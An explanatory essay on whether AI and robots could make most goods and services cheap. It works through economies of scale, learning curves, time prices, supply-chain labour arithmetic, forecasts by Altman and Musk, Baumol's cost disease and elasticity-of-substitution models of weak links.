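# Will AI make the whole economy as cheap as factory goods, and would affordability measures show it?

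## What economies of scale are, and what it means for something to get cheaper

Food and cloth once took most of a working household's income. Machines and large-scale production made both cheap, and some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) and robots to do the same for nearly everything else, including medical care, teaching, housing and repairs. Others think that some work will stay slow and expensive, that land and energy will stay scarce, or that wages will fall along with prices and leave many people no better off. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, counts AI as a general purpose technology, one with many uses that raises productivity throughout the economy, as steam and electricity did. Such technologies can take a long time to raise productivity. Steam power reached British industry in the late eighteenth century, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts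 found that its gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy.

Whether AI can make the whole economy cheap, as happened with food and cloth, depends partly on why factory goods became cheap. It also depends on what "cheap" means, since a product can cost more dollars than it used to and still take fewer hours of work to pay for.

### Fixed cost and marginal cost

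Fixed cost is what a producer pays however much it makes: the building, the machines, the design. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. If the marginal cost is the same at every volume, then

average cost = (fixed cost ÷ quantity) + marginal cost

Economies of scale are the fall in cost per unit as a firm spreads its fixed costs over more output. For example, if a shirt factory costs $100,000 a year to keep open and uses $4 of materials and labour per shirt, each shirt costs $104 when the factory makes 1,000 a year. The cost per shirt falls to $14 at 10,000 shirts, $5 at 100,000, and $4.10 at a million.

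The saving shrinks as output grows. The first tenfold increase takes $90 off the cost of a shirt and the last takes off 90 cents, and no volume brings the cost below $4. A real plant can also become too big to manage well or too far from its customers, which the formula leaves out. How cheap scale alone can make something depends on what one more unit requires. One more haircut requires another half-hour of a hairdresser's time, which is most of the cost, so a chain with a thousand salons cuts hair only a little more cheaply than a single shop.

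### Learning, new machines and cheaper inputs

Factory costs also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with current volume, although people often put the whole decline down to scale.

One of these is learning. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. The *n*th unit costs P₁ × n^(−b), where P₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast costs fall. The saving per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is called the learning rate. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives a rate of 20% for Wright's example. At that rate, if the first aircraft costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about 11. According to *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024),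 the Boston Consulting Group observed the same pattern in various industries in the 1960s, with costs falling at a different rate for each product.

Material costs fell much less with each doubling of cumulative output. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes that Wright's figure for raw materials implies a saving of only about 5% per doubling, although those costs may already have been close to a floor. At that rate, ten doublings still leave about 60% of the original cost. Each doubling also takes more units than the last. A maker that has built a thousand units needs a thousand more to double its total, while one that has built a million needs another million.

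If the shirt factory cuts production from 100,000 shirts to 10,000, it loses its economies of scale and its average cost goes straight back from $5 to $14, but its workers keep most of what they have learned. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) accounts for this difference by including in its equations the production that a technology had already accumulated at the start, which affects learning but not economies of scale.

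New machines and cheaper inputs are a separate cause of falling costs. A better loom or cheaper cotton lowers the cost of a shirt even if the firm makes no more shirts than before and has learned nothing. The data seldom show which cause was at work. *Applying endogenous learning models* warns that a simple learning curve overstates learning because it credits savings from research to experience. Some analysts plot cost against time, as in Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, instead of against cumulative output, as in Wright's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the two patterns can be compatible, and that the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well. When output grows at a steady rate, the same data will fit both.

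If learning from production drives the decline in cost, ordering more robots will make them cheap. If the decline comes mostly from research that would have happened anyway, a large order brings forward much less of the saving.

### What AI adds

Services have gained little from scale because each extra unit takes more of somebody's working time. A school that doubles its pupils and keeps classes the same size must roughly double its teachers. AI changes this in principle, because a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas each new doctor must be trained separately. The research group Epoch AI points out that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

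In an invented example, an hour with a human tutor costs $40, whether a company sells a thousand hours or a million. A software tutor costs $10 million to develop and 50 cents an hour to run. Its average cost per hour is just over $10,000 at a thousand hours, $10.50 at a million, and 60 cents at a hundred million. If the software does the same job as the human tutor, work that had a high marginal cost now has the cost structure of a factory good.

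Epoch AI argues that the gain from scale goes beyond spreading a fixed cost. A better-trained model needs less computation for the same work, so developers can trade computing power used in training against computing power used in running the model. In Epoch's formula, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is the computing power used to run the model, *T* is the computing power used to train it, and *c* is about 1, though this is very uncertain. If *c* is exactly 1, doubling both *I* and *T* quadruples output. Epoch notes that the trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and that any given output needs some minimum amount of computation.

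The marginal cost is therefore low but not zero. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $4 billion running its models and took in $6 billion of revenue during the months in late 2025 when GPT-5 was its flagship model. That is a gross margin of around 30%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary software. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI put training at $4.1 billion and running costs at about $2.7 billion, on revenue of $4.5 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was below its computing costs at the end of 2025, but reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against $5.6 billion of computing costs. Spreading a fixed cost over more sales would produce this change, but so would higher prices or cheaper chips. Anthropic also cannot cancel about 70% by value of its $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, so much of its future computing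 bill is a fixed cost too.

Somebody has to pay the fixed cost, which keeps the price above the marginal cost. In Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a developer trains a model only if its margin on each unit of use, multiplied by expected lifetime use, covers the cost of training. The more people use the model, the smaller that margin can be. Whether it shrinks depends on competition. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of the creative industries, argues that high fixed costs push markets for generated images and music towards a few dominant platforms, because the largest can produce each extra item most cheaply.

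Firms that buy AI have the opposite cost structure to its developer. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a law practice or design studio pays its staff whether or not clients come, but pays for AI by the job. Replacing staff with AI swaps a fixed cost for a marginal one, so the developer gets the economies of scale, and the practice's clients benefit only if the developer lowers its price.

Physical work adds a further cost. Copying software costs almost nothing, but each robot that cooks or nurses needs its own metal, motors, batteries and maintenance. Kishtainy notes that much of the economy is physical, from poaching eggs to soothing a crying toddler. The hourly cost of the machine would set the minimum price for such jobs. Learning and cheaper inputs might lower that cost a great deal, but scale in software alone would not.

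### Three meanings of "cheaper"

The money price of a thing is the number of dollars on the label. Its relative price is its price measured against the prices of other things. Its time price is the number of hours of work needed to buy it:

time price = money price ÷ hourly wage

The *Superabundance Calculator*, an online tool from Human Progress, a project that publishes data on living standards, uses a banana as an example. The banana costs 50 cents when the buyer earns $10 an hour, so it takes three minutes of work to buy. Later it costs 60 cents and the buyer earns $18 an hour, so it takes two minutes. The banana has become 20% more expensive in dollars but a third cheaper in hours of work.

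The banana's relative price depends on how other prices changed. Bananas became 20% cheaper relative to other goods if other prices rose by 50%, but 20% more expensive if other prices didn't change. Relative and time prices can also move in opposite directions. If the wage had risen only to $11, the 60-cent banana would have taken about 3.3 minutes of work to buy, more than before, even if it had become cheaper relative to other goods.

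Relative prices cannot all fall at once, because one thing can become cheaper compared with the rest only if something else becomes more expensive compared with it. The claim that AI will make the whole economy cheap therefore cannot be about relative prices, although they are the right measure of which goods and services are falling behind. Money prices and time prices can all fall at once. Time prices, the hours of work needed to buy things, are much closer to what people usually mean by affordability.

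Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, who popularised time prices in their book and website Superabundance, favour them because they reflect wage growth as well as price changes. Human Progress adds that nobody can inflate or counterfeit an hour. But a time price depends on whose wage is used. A lawyer on $60 an hour earns the price of a 60-cent banana in 36 seconds, while a cleaner on $10 an hour needs more than three and a half minutes. An average wage can rise while the lowest wages stand still, which is a reason to also track the food-to-minimum-wage ratio, the time price of a fixed basket of food at the legal minimum wage. Someone without a job has no wage from which to calculate a time price.

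### Why falling prices in general are a poor test

Some of the best-known forecasts of abundance are about money prices. In PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives*, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, describes dollar prices as the ratio between output and the money supply, so prices fall if output grows faster than money. Economists call a general fall in prices deflation. When prices keep rising but more slowly, they call it disinflation. Fortune (2025) found commentators leaning towards disinflation as the likelier effect of AI.

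Musk's arithmetic is roughly right if the money supply is fixed, but central banks do not hold it fixed. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for inflation of 2% a year. If output grew by 10% in a year and total spending by about 12%, prices would still rise by 2%. The Fed influences spending through interest rates. Lower rates stimulate a weak economy and should raise inflation towards the target, as Fed vice chair Jefferson explains in the speech *Navigating economic shocks*. If AI pushed inflation well below 2%, the Fed would have reason to cut rates until spending caught up. Central banks can fail at this. Japan's consumer prices fell in most years between 1999 and 2012, even with interest rates close to zero.

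Faster productivity growth may not lower inflation, even before the central bank responds. Musalem (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes two opposing effects in the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. Higher productivity cuts production costs, but it also leads households and firms to expect higher incomes, so they spend and invest more today. If the improvement looks lasting, the extra demand can outweigh the fall in costs. In the 1990s, when information technology raised productivity, underlying US inflation fell from about 3% towards 2%, but prices kept rising. More recently, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said that AI spending was reaching the demand side of the economy before the supply side. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reported his remarks alongside a 3.7% rise in prices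 over the year to September, much of it due to higher petrol prices after the outbreak of war with Iran.

So the price level can mislead in both directions. If prices rise by 2% in a year and wages rise by 7%, the time price of the average purchase falls by nearly 5%, even though there is no deflation. If prices fall by 5% and wages fall by 8%, there is deflation, but things take about 3% more work to buy.

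### The three views

The abundance view is that AI and robots will make most goods and services cheap within years or a few decades. The cost-disease view is that work whose productivity hardly rises will become more expensive, because its wages must keep up with the rest of the economy, and will take a growing share of spending. The falling-wages view is that goods may well get cheap while many people can buy less, because AI lowers the value of their work faster than it lowers prices.

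The abundance and cost-disease views differ on how much care, teaching and construction work AI and robots can take over, and on how far cheap inputs can substitute for whatever remains scarce. The falling-wages view adds the question of who will receive the income from the machines, and whether people who now live on wages will get a share.

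## The case that AI will make most goods and services cheap

The strongest argument for the abundance view is that most of the cost of producing things is pay, including the pay of the people who supplied the materials, drove the lorries and built the machines. If AI and robots do that work for a small fraction of the pay, each stage of production passes a saving to the next. This argument would hold whether or not prices in general fell.

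In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (March 2021), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would cause the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero. He argued that goods and services would then become cheaper, because labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain. He asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. That is a fall of about 29% a year, which would reduce the price of a $100 item to about $3 in ten years.

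In Altman's example, robots build a house on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. The house then costs little more than renting the robots, and if other robots built those robots, the rent is low as well. The think tank RethinkX argues more generally in *Why will all products and services get cheaper, not just some?* (2026) that every price contains layers of human work, from mining to the shop counter, and that the same is true of the machines, energy and buildings that look like separate costs.

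### How savings add up along the supply chain

Suppose a firm sells a product for $100. Of that, $50 goes to inputs from other firms, $30 to its own workers and $20 to everything else, such as machines, rent, taxes and profit. Its suppliers divide their revenue in the same proportions, and so do their suppliers.

The suppliers' workers receive 30% of the $50, or $15. The suppliers spend another $25 on inputs of their own, of which $7.50 goes to workers one stage further back. Adding up every stage gives

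total labour = 30 + 15 + 7.50 + 3.75 + … = 30 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $60

So the product contains $60 of labour, twice the last firm's payroll. The other $40 is "everything else" across all stages.

Suppose AI and robots do the work for a tenth of what workers cost, including the cost of the robots. If only the last firm automates, it saves 90% of its $30 labor cost and the price falls by 27%, to $73. If every firm automates, they save 90% of their combined $60 labor cost and the price falls by 54%, to $46. A restaurant with a robot kitchen would therefore save much less if people still grew, packed and delivered its food than if those jobs were automated too.

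The $46 includes $40 of "everything else", and part of that is also labour. If half of that $40 pays for machines and buildings that firms produce in the same way as the product, they are another purchased input. Each firm then spends $60 on inputs, $30 on workers and $10 on what remains. Total labour rises to 30 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $75, and the same 90% cut lowers the price by 67.5%, to $32.50. Altman's idea of robots that build robots relies on this arithmetic.

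The first figure, 60%, is close to the real average. Leaving imports aside, the labour content of everything an economy produces equals labour's share of the income from producing it, which in the United States is a little over half. Labour content varies widely between products. Childcare is almost all labour, while most of the price of a flat in the centre of a large city is for its location.

The example also assumes that each firm lowers its price by everything it saves. Pass-through is the share of a change in costs that reaches the buyer's price. If every firm passes on only 80% of its savings, the price falls by 36% instead of 54%, because each firm keeps some of the saving and leaves less for the next one to pass on. At 50%, the price falls by only 18%. Altman instead expects competition to reduce margins dramatically on most goods and services, including hotel bookings, as he told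 the economist Tyler Cowen in the interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Prices would then fall by more than costs.

### What is left in the price

In the first version of the example, the price would still be $40 if labour were free. Falling from $100 to $40 is slightly more than one halving, so at Altman's pace of one halving every two years, the savings from labour would run out in less than three years. Prices can keep halving for decades only if the other costs collapse too.

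*Moore's Law for Everything* leaves most of these costs out of its house example, since the buyer already has the land and the site provides the materials and power. *There Will Always Be Labor* extends the same reasoning to machines that make other machines, whose value falls to the cost of the natural materials and energy in them. Landowners still collect rent, so the article proposes distributing that rent as a basic income.

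Altman accepts much of this. In his 2021 essay, he named companies and land as the two main sources of future wealth, and expected land to gain value faster because its supply is fixed. In *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that many goods would eventually become dramatically cheaper, while the prices of land and luxury goods might rise even more dramatically. Income from owning something whose supply cannot easily grow is called scarcity rent. If robots halve the cost of building a house while the price of a good plot doubles, a buyer in an expensive city could pay more overall.

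Energy is harder to judge. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expected the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of the electricity that runs it, as data centres come to be built automatically. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about a two-hundredth of a cent at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Long tasks use far more computation than a single query, and machines that dig, lift and drive use far more energy than machines that answer questions. Altman expects energy to become abundant in the 2030s. Elon Musk, whose forecasts are otherwise more sweeping, said that energy was very difficult to generate and might replace money as the currency, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI and Robots Will Cause Deflation, Solve US Debt Crisis*.

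The media scholar Dave Karpf argues in *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train* that labour is not the main driver of costs in housing, health care or higher education, the sectors Altman most wants to make cheaper. He blames zoning rules, short-term lets and wealthy investors for high house prices, and points out that university fees rose while professors' salaries did not.

Karpf's point is strong for housing in expensive cities, where much of the price is land and permission to build, but weaker for universities. Even if professors' pay did not cause the increase in fees, it can be a large part of the cost of a degree. The share of the cost that goes to professors, administrators and other staff limits how much automation could save. Whether a university or a hospital would pass the saving on is a separate question, and Karpf has good reason to doubt that cheaper labour alone would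 make it do so.

### Robots that build robots

Most of the supply chain is physical, so the cost argument depends on robots as well as software. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how robots might become cheap. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. It describes three stages.

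In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Software uses cameras and microphones to watch workers and advise them as they work, while AI also plans the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of the average manual worker, triple output again through better-run firms, and double it once more as office workers move into manual jobs. They round the total to about ten times today's physical output. Only the first two gains would make a product cheaper to make, since the third comes from employing more people. The tripling is also a generous estimate, because it is based on the gap between average and leading firms, and leading firms may also have better equipment and easier markets.

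In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the number of robots could double if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Running the factories day and night under better direction might shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

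The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do the work of six such workers, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in about five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because a rapid expansion would need new factories, and hurried construction is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost. For comparison, the world's stock of factory robots most recently took six years to double.

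The growth then speeds up through the learning effect that Wright found in aircraft. Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable learning curve for robots, so they used figures for other industries. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production, which is close to Wright's 20% saving per doubling. Estimates for agriculture range from two to ten doublings. Production doubles sooner if robots multiply faster. In the third stage, microscopic machines might double in number in days or weeks.

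The authors expect energy to set the final limit, since robots could in principle be made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots, more than 10,000 for every person alive, if each used as much power as a human body. But they warn that some kind of factory or infrastructure might become cheaper more slowly than robots and limit everything else. The calculation therefore shows that energy need not stop robots from becoming very common, and gives little guidance on prices in the next twenty years.

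The evidence on robot prices is much thinner. Davidson and Hadshar cite the investment bank Goldman Sachs as finding that costs recently fell 40% a year, compared with its earlier forecast of 15–20%. They put the price of a humanoid robot in 2025 at $30,000 to $150,000. Over five years, a 40% annual fall would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $8,000, while annual falls of 15–20% would cut it to between $33,000 and $44,000.

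A $100,000 robot that worked 20 hours a day for three years would cost about $4.60 an hour before electricity, repairs and supervision. Labourers in the United States earn $13 to $26 an hour, so the robot would already be cheaper if it could do the job equally well. If it worked at a quarter of a person's speed, it would cost about $18 to do what a person does in an hour, and would save little or nothing. How soon robots cut the cost of physical work therefore depends more on what they can do than on how fast their purchase price falls.

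Even capable robots would take time to spread. A participant in a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots, and thought no such prototype was close. The participant compared this to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, which has working technology but still needs years to expand. RethinkX expects large numbers of humanoid robots before 2030, but still expects the whole change to take 15 to 20 years. The two forecasts differ mainly on when the spread will begin.

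### Who predicts abundance, and by when

Altman's claims have become narrower since 2021. At a seminar recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he said that the cost of *intelligence* would halve every two years or every 18 months. He also told the audience to take his technological predictions more seriously than his economic ones, which were "probably bad". The other speaker, the Brookings Institution economist William Gale, did not take Altman's "everything" literally. He thought Altman could claim to be right if productivity doubled every four years in half of the economy. Even that would raise overall productivity by about 9% a year at first, compared with a long-run American average of about 2%.

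By late 2025 Altman's price forecasts differed from one good to another. He told Cowen he would be very disappointed if food were not cheaper within a decade. He also expected health care to become cheaper, because cures or cheap treatments would replace expensive care for chronic disease. He thought housing looked "super hard" and saw no direct way for AI to make it cheaper soon.

In January 2026 Altman repeated the broad claim. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation* reports that he told a livestreamed meeting things would become "radically cheaper" unless governments got policy badly wrong. As an example, he said that by the end of the year someone who spent $1,000 on running AI could quickly produce software that had taken a team much longer. Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter* adds that he excepted areas where social or government factors intervene.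 With housing and luxury goods also excepted, the forecast covers much less of a household's spending than "everything" did.

Musk makes bigger claims and gives earlier dates:

- In November 2025 he said that work would be optional and money irrelevant in 10 to 20 years, as reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (2025).
- Around the start of December 2025 he guessed that within three years output would grow faster than the money supply. Deflation might follow, he told an interviewer, according to Fortune. That puts the test at the end of 2028.
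- In April 2026 he called for a "universal high income", paid by federal cheque, as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He said that there would be no inflation because output would grow far faster than money.
- In June 2026 he said that robots would produce so much that they would run out of things to do for people, as Fortune (2026) reported.

By July he was predicting that money would not matter in 2036. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who shares much of his optimism, replied that this would be true only if politics allowed the abundance, according to Fortune (2026). Khosla treats making things cheaply and sharing the benefits fairly as separate problems.

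The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is more cautious about how widely prices will fall. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that technology lowers prices every year in lightly regulated markets such as software and televisions, but is "virtually forbidden" from doing so in education, health care and housing (Fortune, 2023). In *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, published by a16z, Danco (2025) expects some goods and services to become orders of magnitude cheaper and others to become more expensive. The cost-disease view concerns the second group.

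Most of these people would profit if others believed them. Altman's company sells AI, and The Rundown AI reported that he said in August 2026 that it would "definitely" build humanoid robots. Musk's Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus. Khosla's firm and a16z invest in technology companies, and the disclosures on Danco's page link to a list of a16z's investments. These interests don't affect the supply-chain arithmetic, which anyone can check. They matter more for the dates, because readers have to rely on the forecaster's judgement of how soon machines will be able to do the work.

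### Musk's ratio of money to goods

Musk's deflation forecast, as Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive US debt crisis* reports it, rests on his ratio between output and money. The usual version of this idea in economics has one more term:

price level = (money supply × velocity) ÷ output

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent on output. If the money supply grows by 6%, output grows by 10% and velocity stays the same, prices fall by nearly 4%. If velocity also rises by 4%, prices hardly change. Musk's ratio leaves out velocity, which can change a lot. In 2020 the American money supply grew by about a quarter while output shrank, so the ratio implied very high inflation. Consumer prices rose by little more than 1% that year because people held much of the new money, and inflation rose sharply only in 2021.

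An article from the Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, similarly objects to Musk calling his rule "a statement of fact", because more output lowers prices only if other things stay equal. The three-year date also requires much faster growth. If the money supply grows by 5% a year and velocity is steady, prices fall only if output grows by more than 5% a year, over twice the usual American rate.

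Musk's proposed remedy for deflation would make his forecast harder to test. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* quotes him urging the US Treasury to send money directly to people, because "we will desperately be fighting deflation". If the Treasury sent enough, prices would not fall however productive the robots were, even though goods and services would be just as abundant.

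Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, replied to Musk that AI and robots would not produce more than money or demand could absorb, and that a universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*, gives no evidence. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist calls Musk's no-inflation forecast possible but naive and oversimplified.

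*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Musk is almost certainly right that AI will push prices down, as other productive technologies have done, but rejects the prediction of mass unemployment and the proposal to send people cheques. Its example is translation, which AI has done well for some time. A 2023 investigation by the journalist Timothy Lee found that prices had fallen and people were buying more translation. Some translators moved into legal and medical work, some used AI to do more, and others left the trade. This supports the first step in the cost argument, that automating a task makes it cheaper, but the cost of translation is nearly all labour, and the work needs no robots or land.

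Goods in the AI supply chain have recently become more expensive. Fortune (2026) reported in May that demand from AI data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and batteries, and that Goldman Sachs expected computers and non-Apple smartphones to cost about 10% more by the end of the year. An analyst at the investment bank Stifel said the prices of technology goods were rising faster than wages for the first time in 65 years, so buying them took more hours of work. Abundance could still come later, since firms have to build the data centres before they can save on labour, but these price rises are evidence against a quick start to the deflation Musk expects.

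The argument from costs does not depend on his ratio or his date. In the worked example, automating every stage cuts the product's price from $100 to $46. For someone who still earns $20 an hour, its time price falls from 5 hours to 2.3. The time price falls just as far if the central bank prevents deflation and wages rise in proportion to prices, provided the person still has a job and AI has not cut their pay.

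## The case that slow-improving work will hold prices up

The price of the product in the worked example falls from $100 to $46 only if AI and robots take over work at every stage of production. The cost-disease view is about the work people still do.

### Baumol's two sectors

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol divided the economy into a sector where output per hour keeps rising, roughly manufacturing, and one where it hardly rises, roughly services. He assumed that wages in both sectors rise as fast as productivity in the fast-improving one. An employer in the slow sector who paid less would lose workers to the other.

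Suppose an hour of work pays $20 and produces either one shirt or one haircut, so each costs $20, ignoring materials. New machines then raise output to ten shirts an hour, while a haircut still takes an hour. If a shirt still sells for $20, an hour of shirtmaking now brings in $200. Factories compete for workers until pay reaches $200 an hour, and a salon has to pay the same and charge $200 for a haircut. If pay stays at $20 instead, the price of a shirt falls to $2 and a haircut still costs $20. Which of these happens depends mostly on the central bank. Either way, a haircut now costs as much as ten shirts instead of one, although hairdressers work as well as before.

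The time price of a shirt has fallen from an hour to six minutes, while a haircut's is still an hour. Neither takes more work to buy than it used to, and people can have more of both. When both took an hour, a town that divided 100 hours of work equally got 50 shirts and 50 haircuts. With the new machines, it can spend 10 hours on shirts and 90 on haircuts and get 100 shirts and 90 haircuts. Haircuts now take 90% of the town's spending, up from 50%, but the town is better off. A growing share of spending on health care or teaching therefore doesn't prove that people can afford less of them.

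But one shirt and one haircut together used to take two hours of work and now take an hour and six minutes. Even if shirts became free, the pair would still take an hour, so the time price can fall by at most half for a household that wants equal numbers of each.

Economic growth slows for the same reason. In a blog post on cost disease, Coey (2025) shows that the economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. If shirt output per hour rises 10% a year and haircut output per hour stays the same, the economy grows 5% a year when shirts are half of spending, but only 1% when they are a tenth.

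### How well the model fits past prices

American prices have moved roughly as Baumol's model predicts. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a review in the journal Intereconomics, reports that between 1990 and 2020 the prices of health care, education and childcare rose much faster than consumer prices in general, while clothing, food and televisions became cheaper relative to other things. Slow productivity growth is one possible cause, but regulation and restricted supply can also push up the prices of these services.

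One objection is that official statistics understate productivity growth in services because they miss improvements in quality. As the review points out, a constant error does not affect growth rates. But if hospitals treat patients better every year and the statistics miss it, the error grows every year. The review's stronger reply is that several studies found mismeasurement could not explain all of the weakness in services, and that Baumol's predictions also held in industries whose output is easier to measure.

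The economist Nicholas Oulton raised a different objection in 2001. Firms buy many services, such as accounting, cleaning and IT support, from other firms. If an accounting firm becomes even slightly more productive, its clients' costs fall, so the economy can shift towards such services and still grow faster. The review reports a test of this by Jochen Hartwig and Hagen Krämer in six large economies. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, was falling in business services, so their expansion slowed economic growth. Oulton suspects that the measured fall is an error. AI could change the result, since much of this work happens on a computer. If it made business services steadily more productive, their growing share of the economy would speed up growth, as Oulton argued.

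Baumol's model also assumes that everyone's pay keeps up with productivity in the fast sector. In the shirt example, a haircut stays affordable because the buyer's wage rises as fast as the hairdresser's. Baumol warned in 2012 that the cost disease hurts the poor most, because people whose pay lags cannot keep buying services as they become more expensive.

### Weak links

The reasoning about shirts and haircuts also applies to the tasks that go into a single product. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet the user is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Such a task is called a weak link because production cannot do without it and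 it limits output however cheap the other tasks become. In a recorded talk, the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones treats weak links and Baumol's cost disease as the same insight, that growth depends on "what's essential and yet hard to improve".

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti put weak links into a model of the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the others. When σ is below one, use rises proportionally less than the price falls, so firms spend a smaller share on the cheaper task.

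Suppose some tasks become completely free. Call the amount of those tasks *F* and the amount of all other tasks *R*. In the model,

output^(−k) = a × F^(−k) + b × R^(−k), where k = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

The constants *a* and *b* set how important each group is. Each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of total costs. If the free tasks made up a share *s* of costs, their term was a share *s* of the sum. As *F* becomes unlimited, its term shrinks to zero, because the exponent is negative, and the sum falls to (1 − s) of what it was. Solving for output gives

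new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so free software would raise output by about 2% (1 ÷ 0.98). If tasks that make up half of all costs became free, output would double. With σ = 0.8, the exponent is −4, and output would instead rise 16-fold. The table gives the multiple for other cases.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
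|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

At σ = 1 no task is essential, and making even one task free would make output infinite. When σ is below 1, the forecast depends as much on σ as on how much AI can do. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer earns about a third of GDP, and that free and unlimited AI for all of it would raise output by only 18% (the formula gives 19%). The blog Conversable Economist (2026), whose author edits the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a 19% gain from AI that replaces half of all inputs, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2 rather than 0.3.

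These estimated gains are probably too low, because the formula holds the amount of all other work fixed. It assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks add nothing, whereas in Baumol's example the shirtmakers became hairdressers. In Jones and Tonetti's example, office workers earn a third of GDP, other workers earn a third, and the owners of machines and buildings get the rest. If every office worker moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already doing it, the amount of that work would double, and output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Retraining on that scale would take years, so the gain would start nearer 19%.

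Weak links can also keep a price up when AI does most of a job. In slides for a talk on 1 May 2026, Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. Jones argues that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise pay for the remaining tasks, but that pay falls when AI does every task, as it may for Uber drivers. Scans do not necessarily get cheaper for patients when radiologists read them faster but earn more.

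### The evidence on how easily tasks replace each other

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in general. Those estimates should be higher than σ because they include the effect of firms moving whole tasks from workers to machines, which σ excludes.

Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that supports an average elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. Other recent papers give 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. If the inputs that make up half of all costs became free, output would rise by 35% at σ = 0.3 but fivefold at σ = 0.7.

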